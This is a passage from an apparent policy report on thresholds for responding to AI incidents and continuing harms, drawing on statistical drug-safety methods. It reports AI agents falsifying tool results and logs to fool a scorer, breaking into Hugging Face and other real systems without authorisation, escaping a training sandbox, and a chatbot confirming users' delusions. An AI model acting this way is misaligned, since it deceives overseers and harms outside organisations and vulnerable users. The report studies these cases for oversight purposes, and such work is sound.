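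The agents also tried to conceal their cheating. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified, though all the cases they saw were trials that were easy to notice. Agents altered some activity logs too, but METR and Redwood didn't see them change the records the transcripts came from. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. These findings are mildly reassuring about how much monitoring can detect today, but they also show agents looking for ways to falsify records without being told to. A company should therefore count each attempt as a serious precursor, even if it fails.

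The investigation excluded the signals from May and June, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. The public history of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, the company that missed them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it in such detail, but its account shouldn't be the only one.

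### Had OpenAI passed its own red line?

Several specialists argued in July that the attack met OpenAI's definition of a Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of the specialists. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, said a plain reading would lead to the same conclusion.

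OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once the company finished its review. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would then take the matter to its safety committees under the framework.

Johnson conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included every level.

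The incident better fits the other route, in which a model given only a broad goal carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The attack took hundreds of agents that shared their discoveries, and OpenAI could argue that the definition concerns what one model can do. That would be a poor defence in practice, because a company that runs one model can easily run hundreds of copies.

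OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, so the dispute over whether the attack had crossed a threshold made little difference to that model. But a threshold isn't much use as a trigger if experts can't tell whether a real attack on a company has crossed it. A simpler rule, such as halting work on any model that gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would have settled the question on the day OpenAI learned of the attack.

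A similar argument arose in February over the lower level, High. Critics said OpenAI had omitted safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do this. Johnson pointed out in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days.

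### Tests at other companies, and access to Medicare

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents from their own tests. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations because the tests were misconfigured.

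Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July that the Anthropic tests went back to April, which would mean at least three months passed between the first test and the disclosure. Anthropic announced its findings only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and other developers may well find more incidents if they search their old logs. The wrong configuration was a precursor, like the document company's wrongly set permission, because it was dangerous from the moment somebody made the mistake. Checking each test's settings before it started could have caught the mistake without any knowledge of how the model would behave.

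Another OpenAI case involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Any alarm in June therefore either didn't go off or didn't reach anyone who recognised what had happened.

The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI learned of the access in August and took between ten days and nearly six weeks to tell the government, depending on the date it learned. The GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting breaches shows what legislators elsewhere consider feasible, though it doesn't govern a breach of an Australian system. A company needs time to confirm what its agents did, but the affected organisation can start protecting itself before then if it is told of the suspicion.

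### The September training incident

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

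The closest comparison is 8 July, when the ExploitGym agents regained internet access. OpenAI's next alert about them came 11.5 days later, so detection in September was about 1,100 times as fast.

Some of that improvement may reflect an easier case, since OpenAI had just spent two months preparing for agents that reach the internet, and this was one model making the same kind of escape. The monitoring also didn't prevent the escape, so OpenAI still depended on the model doing little harm in its first quarter of an hour. But the incident is the best evidence so far that the new arrangements work, because it was live and not a replay.

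The pause was long relative to the event because OpenAI was responding to what the escape revealed about the isolation of its training systems, which it had already tightened after July. A second failure of the same barrier is good evidence that the first repair was incomplete, and it justifies a stronger response than the damage alone would.

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police is a different kind of threshold. The danger comes from a user, the threshold depends on a reviewer's judgement of what that user wrote, and OpenAI responds by telling someone outside the company.

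In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff banned the account and considered contacting the Canadian police, but decided that the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

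OpenAI relaxed the rule after the shooting. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI has said it would have referred the account under the new rule.

The old rule set a very late trigger. Someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a company that waits for signs of imminence will usually miss the case or learn of it with hardly any time to act. Banning the account removed one way of using ChatGPT to plan violence, but it left the person just as dangerous and meant OpenAI could no longer monitor the account.

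A lower threshold can also harm people. Most people who write violent things to a chatbot will never attack anyone, and many are writing fiction or venting anger. A false alarm could send armed police to their homes. If one in 1,000 flagged users went on to commit violence, referring all 1,000 would expose 999 harmless people to an investigation, and some who needed help would stop confiding in anyone. A milder first step would be to send uncertain cases to threat-assessment specialists, who could pass on only the most serious. The company's reviewers would then not have to predict violence from a chat log.

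### Comparing the cases

| Case | First signal, and who saw it | Rule at the time | What the company did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unexpected failures, seen during internal use | Apparently a judgement | Paused access, then restored it with more safeguards | Some access restored by 20 July 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Forbidden internet access around 26 May, seen by an internal team | Judgement of on-call staff | Restarted tests after repairs in early July, then stopped them on 19 July | About 54 days from first sighting to final stop |
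| Anthropic's tests | Access to real organisations, in tests going back to April | No known trigger | Disclosed the incidents in late July | 3 to 4 months |
| Medicare | Access in June, known to OpenAI in August | No known trigger | Told the government on 10 September | 10 to 14 weeks |
| September training run | Internet access on 20 September, flagged by a monitor | Pause unless staff can clear a severe alert within 30 minutes | Paused training for 11 days | 18 minutes until a person began the review |
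| School shooting | Violent chats in June 2025, flagged by a monitor and read by staff | Refer if the risk is imminent and credible | Banned the account without telling the police | About 8 months from flag to shooting |

The times measure different things, so they don't rank the companies. They do show where each process failed.

In the Hugging Face case, people saw precursors and alarms went off, but OpenAI had no threshold at which the test had to stop regardless of what the person on call thought. The case of the long-running model also had precursors and no evident threshold, but the people involved made a better decision. Judgement can work, but OpenAI used it well in one case and badly in the other within a few months.

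The school shooting had a precursor and a threshold, but the threshold was too high, or at least depended on evidence the company was unlikely to get. The Medicare case and Anthropic's tests seem to have had neither a recognised precursor nor a working trigger, and the companies found out long afterwards. In the September case the threshold worked quickly, but it covered only the escape itself and nothing that came before it. The configuration error had presumably been there for some time, and OpenAI could have found it by checking.

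### The signals that led nowhere

The alert of 27 June is easy to pick out in hindsight, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI hasn't settled on how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

On 27 June, the people on call didn't know which alert would matter. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to probe computer systems, so a monitor will often flag them for doing what they were asked to do. Leaving the test running looks understandable if OpenAI had closed 500 similar alerts that spring without consequence, but careless if it had closed only three. Alerts that come to nothing rarely appear in incident reports, so outsiders can't tell which number is closer to the truth.

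The cost-loss rule offers a way to judge the decision without relying on how things turned out. Suppose that stopping the test for a few days would have cost $200,000, that a break-in at another company would cost $50 million, and that stopping would avert half of that loss. These figures are invented, but they give

$200,000/(0.5 × $50 million) = 0.008

Staff should then have stopped the test if more than about 1 in 125 alerts of this kind led to a break-in. The responders had also established that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and using it to move through the network. With that evidence, the risk was probably well above 1 in 125, so stopping was the better choice even if most such stops would have proved unnecessary. The case for stopping in late May is less clear, since one team had seen a few odd events in training and may have had no reason to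 connect them with an attack.

The same bias affects the research into causes. Once OpenAI knew what behaviour was involved in this incident, it improved its monitor's ability to recognise that behaviour, then used the monitor to find earlier examples. Serious communication rose during a training run that contributed to a model that later attacked someone, but it may also have risen in runs that produced well-behaved models. As with Texas City, a fair test would have to include cases in which no disaster followed.

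METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data for similar incidents. Such a search could supply the missing count of similar incidents. OpenAI could provide part of that count sooner by publishing how many alerts like the one on 27 June it received in the first half of 2026, and how many it closed without stopping anything.

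## How can harm be noticed when no single case is serious?

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no single event that starts or ends it. A chatbot that slightly worsened the judgement of a small share of its users, week after week, would cause this kind of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because it began and ended on particular days and had a victim that could report it.

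Event-based triggers don't suit ongoing conditions at any threshold. If a company had to alert a regulator each time a user showed signs of psychosis, alerts about ChatGPT would go out nearly every second, and the regulator would learn nothing from them. California's threshold for catastrophic risk would never be reached, because it applies to a single incident and these cases don't form one. The procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed is also unsuited to ongoing conditions, because any harm from a product used everywhere permanently meets its criteria for cross-border spread. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm one model causes across many people.

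### OpenAI's 0.07 per cent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group.

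About 560,000 people make up 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These people showed possible signs of illness in a conversation, but OpenAI didn't diagnose them, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. (Gomez and colleagues give a similar number but mistakenly include suicidal thoughts in it.)

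### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what the chatbot itself contributes. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, where Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In one group of cases, users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED".

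A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because grading a "moderate" conversation as "severe" would still pass, and the 0.076 per cent figure depends on telling those two grades apart.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss much of this harm, and its satisfaction scores may improve as the harm gets worse.

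### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter real photos, including by removing people's clothes, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The chatbot Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, The New York Times (2026) reported. Three groups estimated how many were sexualised.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
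|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics, a research group | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

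The gap between 41 and 65 per cent exists mostly because the groups counted different things, and it is too large to be explained by chance. The Center counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Chance matters more for the rarest category, sexualised images of children. The Center found 101 of these and scaled this up to more than 23,000, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. With so few cases, the true total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

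For images of children, the right threshold is a single sexualised image. For images of adults, a threshold on the share that were sexualised would have revealed the problem within hours, without advanced statistics. At the Center's rate, a reviewer checking 20 random images would have expected to find 13 sexualised ones. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after launch, and limited the undressing of real people on 14 January, 16 days after launch.

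Unlike a pure standing condition, the flood of images had a clear start, but it was just as hard to record. A single AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers all three million images, so counting entries gives the flood the same weight as one chatbot's bad answer to one customer. The legal response has also been slow. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked X on 5 January to explain itself within four days and then opened a formal investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

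### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators have worked for decades on harms that look ordinary in any single case. If one person faints after taking a pill, that doesn't show the pill caused it, because people also faint for other reasons. Regulators collect such reports from doctors and patients, but they often don't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported.

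The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) avoids both problems by comparing reports only with other reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)]/[c/(c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports for the drug that mention the side effect, and b is the number that don't. The letters c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs combined. If 20 of a drug's 400 reports mention fainting (5 per cent), and 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs do (1 per cent), the PRR is 5.

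The usual cut-offs for a signal are at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug made no difference, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 1 time in 20. In the example, chi-squared is about 63. A drug that passes all three cut-offs goes to an investigator, who may well find an innocent explanation.

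A regulator could use the same formula on complaints about chatbots, but two weaknesses would matter more there. If all the main chatbots flatter their users in the same way, every PRR will be close to 1 and none will stand out. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If the drug's maker changed the packaging and 1,200 people wrote in about it, fainting would fall to 20 of 1,600 reports and the PRR to 1.25, though just as many people had fainted.

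### Testing every week without too many false alarms

A regulator that repeats an ordinary statistical test every week will sooner or later get a false alarm about a harmless product, because each test is another chance for one. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for monitoring drugs and vaccines, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. (A CUSUM chart has no such limit and will eventually give one.)

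Let c be the number of cases so far and μ the number expected by now if the product is harmless. When c is larger than μ, the test calculates

LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises as the cases fit the assumption of no harm less well. The alarm goes off when the LLR passes a limit fixed in advance. If the regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm and plans to stop monitoring once 10 cases would have been expected under that assumption, the limit is about 3.5.

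Suppose 4 cases were expected by now. Ten actual cases give an LLR of 3.2, which is too low to trigger the alarm, while 11 give 4.1, which is high enough. A single test at the 5 per cent level would have needed only 9 cases. The regulator has to wait for two more cases but can check the data every day.

The formula needs a good value for μ, the expected number of cases. In medicine, hospital records often provide one, but nobody has an equivalent for delusions that a chatbot encouraged.

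### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. In earlier trials, a bowel obstruction called intussusception had occurred in 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

By early July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the obstruction after vaccination. Infants had been getting it before the vaccine existed, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year, and doctors had by then given about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

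1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 1/52 ≈ 15

The number of reported cases was no higher than expected, so MaxSPRT would not have raised an alarm. But officials knew that doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see, so 15 reports probably meant many more than 15 cases. Most of the reported cases had also begun within a week of a dose, and early results from other studies also suggested a link to the vaccine. In July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated. Larger studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October. Later estimates put the risk at around one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

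The first response was easy to reverse, and officials didn't wait for proof. Even so, the United States didn't have another rotavirus vaccine until 2006. The suspension was reasonable there because rotavirus rarely killed American children. But in poorer countries, rotavirus killed several hundred thousand children a year, and the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed a risk of 1 in 10,000.

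### Finding the group that is being harmed

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts sequential testing to reports from individuals about any system, including AI. The test checks whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. It requires the make-up of the user population, but not the total number of cases.

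The version that they find most useful works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users, and the database's managers will accept up to twice that share, 20 per cent, among the reports. They start with an imaginary dollar. Each report from the group multiplies it by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20 per cent of reports come from the group, the bet is fair:

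0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

Fair bets rarely make anyone rich. The chance that the dollar ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the betting goes on. With 29 groups and a limit of $290 for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 in 10. If half of the reports came from the group, the dollar would typically pass $290 after about 31 reports. (The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.)

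Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With the limit set at twice a group's normal share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Other versions and limits needed between 34 and 111 reports. This is fast, but the replay started from a side effect that is now well known. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis among all the other complaints.

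Their second, harder dataset covered 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders in 2019, in 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reports existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated who would complain about being refused. With the limit at 1.2 times a group's normal share, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average. Applicants with healthy finances in the flagged groups had actually been refused about 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as average. With the limit at 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

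A group can also stand out because its members complain more readily. If they are 25 per cent more likely than average to report a harm, and their share of reports is 1.75 times the normal share, their rate of harm is only 1.4 times normal (1.75/1.25). In one mortgage simulation, where the applicants with the worst finances complained most, a faster version of the test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5 per cent above normal.

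These methods suit harms that people notice, such as a refused loan or a fake nude photo of themselves. They work much less well for the harm that Sharma and colleagues measured, since someone who believes that Claude has uncovered a plot against them has no reason to report Claude. Somebody has to look at the conversations to find that kind of harm.

### How many users it takes to see a small rise

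Suppose the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent. That would be 80,000 more people a week. To detect it, an analyst could compare a random group of users from before the rise with another from after it. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]/(p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

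where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.0007 and p<sub>2</sub> = 0.0008,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0015/0.00000001 ≈ 1.2 million

OpenAI has many times 1.2 million users. A university team that persuaded 10,000 people to share their chats would expect to find seven cases, and the rate would have to roughly triple before the team could reliably detect the increase. Outsiders therefore can't check a provider's figures by collecting their own. They need access to the provider's data, or at least to someone independent who has it.

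### When the measurement changes instead of the users

A large sample removes chance but not errors in the classifier, the software that flags conversations. Let p be the true rate, s the share of true cases that the classifier flags and f its false-positive rate, the share of other users whom it flags wrongly. The rate that the company measures is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If 0.05 per cent of users show signs of illness, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of all users, the measured rate is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 per cent. If an update then causes one more mistake for every 10,000 users, the measured rate rises to 0.08 per cent, which would look like 80,000 more people showing signs of illness. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers and that later figures may not be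 comparable with earlier ones.

The company can find out which has happened by having clinicians read some of the flagged conversations. If only the false positives have increased, 0.04 of the 0.08 is genuine, or about 200 of 400 flags. If the true rate has increased, 0.05 of the 0.08 is genuine, or about 250 of 400. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The clinicians should also read some older flagged conversations, mixed in without labels, in case their own standards have shifted. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's responses on these subjects, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

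A change in what people use a chatbot for can mislead in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if Claude handled conversations about relationships no better than before. Companies should therefore track the rate for each kind of use separately.

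### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance is the rate or amount of a continuing harm above which someone must respond. Gomez and colleagues take the idea from finance, where the Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A bank might decide that its customers can manage without online payments for one day but not two. It accepts that failures will happen and plans to keep them within that limit.

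Similarly, financial firms compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set limit. The EU's 2018 standards for payment security also fix the response. A firm may skip some identity checks on online card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13 per cent. If the rate stays above that for two quarters in a row, the firm must resume the checks, even if no single fraud was serious.

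For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest triggers for a sudden rise above the baseline, for a sustained increase and for crossing a fixed level in a particular category of harm. With invented levels and responses, a chatbot company's rules might be:

| Trigger | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise | 0.08% of users in any week | Clinicians read 400 flagged conversations within a week |
| Sustained rise | Above 0.08% for four weeks, and the clinicians' check shows it is real | The company reverses recent changes to the model and tells the regulator |
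| Fixed ceiling | 0.10%, whatever the baseline | An outside reviewer decides what the company must change |
| Rise in one group | Twice the group's own baseline | The company adds protections for that group |

Statistical significance would be a poor trigger here. If the company counts all 800 million users, chance moves the weekly total of 560,000 by only about 1,500 either way, so even a trivial change will be statistically significant. The trigger levels have to reflect how large a rise matters.

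The last row is included because an overall average can hide a sharp rise in one group. If teenagers are 5 per cent of users and their rate doubles to 0.14 per cent, the overall rate rises only from 0.07 to 0.0735 per cent. Gomez and colleagues also argue that the same harm should count as more severe when it affects children or people who are already ill. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and mental health risks, but that nobody uses those estimates to grade incidents.

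### Categories, continuous data and a baseline

Companies first need to agree on what to count. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent are not directly comparable, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users in a week, by their apparent state of mind, while for Anthropic's figure Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, by what Claude might do to the user's beliefs. The unit alone makes a large difference, since OpenAI's 0.07 per cent of users corresponds to only 0.01 per cent of messages. Gomez and colleagues note that banks could monitor operational losses against tolerances only after they had agreed on common categories.

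The second need is continuous data. Both companies published snapshots, which can't show a trend. To look for one, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and Sharma and colleagues can't tell which. If Anthropic had run one fixed classifier on a random sample every week and kept only the counts, it would at least know whether the increase went beyond people who leave ratings.

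Companies have to share categories and data before they set tolerances. Gomez and colleagues warn that otherwise each company will in effect choose its own baseline, and nobody will examine the differences.

### A baseline can make existing harm look normal

A steady rate of 0.07 per cent can still be too high, as with the document company's four precursors a week. The fixed ceiling in the table partly addresses this, but someone has to choose the ceiling, and a company will prefer one it already meets.

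It would help to set a tolerance for the chatbot's behaviour as well as for the state of its users, because a company can stop its model from agreeing with delusions even though it can't cure a user's mania. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. If that is right, the old rate was avoidable, and the tolerance should now be at least 65 per cent lower. Lowering the tolerance after every confirmed improvement would stop the old rate from becoming acceptable again. It would also give companies a reason to understate their improvements, so someone outside the company should measure them.

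### Did the chatbot cause it?

People who use chatbots heavily differ from people who don't. Someone who can't sleep during a manic episode may turn to ChatGPT at four in the morning because nobody else is awake. The 0.07 per cent could therefore include many people whose use of ChatGPT was a result of their illness rather than its cause. Reviewing individual cases can't settle the question either, because Gomez and colleagues found that it is impossible to tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

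A provider can get better evidence when it releases a new model. If it gives the new version to a random 1.2 million users and keeps another random 1.2 million on the old one, the two groups will be alike in everything except the model. A difference of 0.01 percentage points would then be good evidence that the model caused it, provided the new model's style doesn't make the classifier less accurate. Providers often release updates in stages anyway, so this would add little cost. However, they would have to stop early if the new version turned out worse, and the comparison wouldn't show whether using either version is worse than using none.

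Uncertainty about causes, like the risk of false alarms, is a much stronger argument against withdrawing a product that also comforts many people than against having clinicians read 400 conversations.

### What the monitoring costs in privacy

To measure delusions or suicidal thoughts, a company has to analyse the most private things people type. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which AI models read the conversations and people mostly see summaries of large groups of them. This protects users reasonably well, but it limited the findings. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so if someone acted on Claude's advice and said in a new chat a week later that they regretted it, the study could not link the two chats. The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low for reasons like this.

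Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging raises privacy concerns even when companies remove names or combine records, because attackers may still work out who someone is. Users who know about the monitoring may also stop confiding in the chatbot. The measured rate would then fall, making it look as though the company had made its product safer.

A count is less intrusive than a referral to the police, because the company can learn that a rate has risen without identifying anyone. It can delete the conversations and keep weekly totals by topic and age group. The clinicians' check is the hardest part to do privately, because someone has to read real conversations. The company could limit the check to users who have agreed to it, but people in a paranoid episode are probably the least likely to agree, and the check most needs to include them.

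## How can a threshold work when the harm appears years later?

A tolerance for a continuing harm is useful only if the harm appears while there is still time to act. If the harm appears years after people use the product, a company can count every case correctly and still respond far too late. The company has to set its threshold on something it can observe sooner: how many people use the product, an early sign of harm, or whether anyone has produced new evidence of safety by an agreed date.

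### How much harm is already on the way

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in its first year and the number doubles every year. Each year of use carries a 1 in 100 chance of a harm that appears exactly ten years later. (The figures are invented.) The first ten cases appear in year 11. By the end of that year, total use has reached

1,000 × (2<sup>11</sup> − 1) = 2,047,000 user-years

That much use leads to about 20,470 cases. If the company withdraws the chatbot that day, 20,460 of them will still appear. If researchers need three more years to establish the cause, 150 cases will have appeared by then, and about 163,700 more will follow.

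While use grows at a steady rate, use so far will eventually cause roughly 2<sup>L/d</sup> cases for each one already visible, where L is the delay between use and harm (the latency) and d is the time use takes to double.

| Use doubles every | Harm after 1 year | Harm after 5 years | Harm after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |

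The document company's formula for a spreading leak also applies here, with the latency added to the response time. If use doubles every year, the latency is ten years and 1,000 eventual cases are unacceptable, the trigger is 1,000/1,024, which is less than one case.

A product's user base cannot keep doubling forever. ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, a number that could double only three more times before it ran out of people. The ratio falls once growth stops, but ten years' worth of harm has yet to appear.

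### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases in which officials had early evidence of a hazard and did little about it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim.

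A government study of 363 workers in 1930 found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more, and in none of those employed for less than four. A factory with mostly new staff would therefore have looked safe. The study left out workers who had quit because of ill health, so it probably understated the problem.

Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. By 1964, most experts also accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. When Britain set a new limit in 1969, it still did not take either cancer into account. Its full ban on asbestos took effect in 1999.

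Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The earlier ban would still have left more than 18,000 victims, presumably in large part because of exposure before 1965.

At each stage, people could argue that factories had become less dusty since the exposures that made workers ill. Nobody could test the claim for another 20 to 40 years, a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". The problem could be worse for AI, because companies replace their models often. By the time a ten-year study of a chatbot is finished, the company can truthfully say it withdrew that model long ago.

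### DES, 1938 to 1971

Chemists first made diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, in 1938. A report that it increased cancer in animals appeared the same year. American regulators approved it in 1947 for preventing miscarriage, and several million pregnant women took it.

In 1970 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital reported a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women. By April 1971 they had an eighth case and had traced the cause to the drug DES. Ibarreta and Swan's *The DES story* reports that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew approval of DES for use in pregnancy that November, but some European countries took up to 12 years longer.

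The discovery depended on luck. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, and the hospital saw a cluster because doctors had run early experiments with DES there. Ibarreta and Swan think the danger might have stayed unrecognised if the seven women had gone to different hospitals. Doctors might then also have missed the much more common damage, such as malformed wombs.

In 1953, a large randomised trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. Ibarreta and Swan argue that a review should then have ended its use in pregnancy, because a drug with no benefit can't justify any risk of cancer. The cancers took about 20 years to appear, but a trial could measure the benefit within months.

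### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of early action reply that regulators often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested this by collecting 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They confirmed only four:

- American officials planned in 1971 for the return of a corn disease, which did much less damage than they had feared.
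- The United States began a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, but no epidemic came.
- It required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977.
- Its regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, despite evidence that irradiated food was safe to eat.

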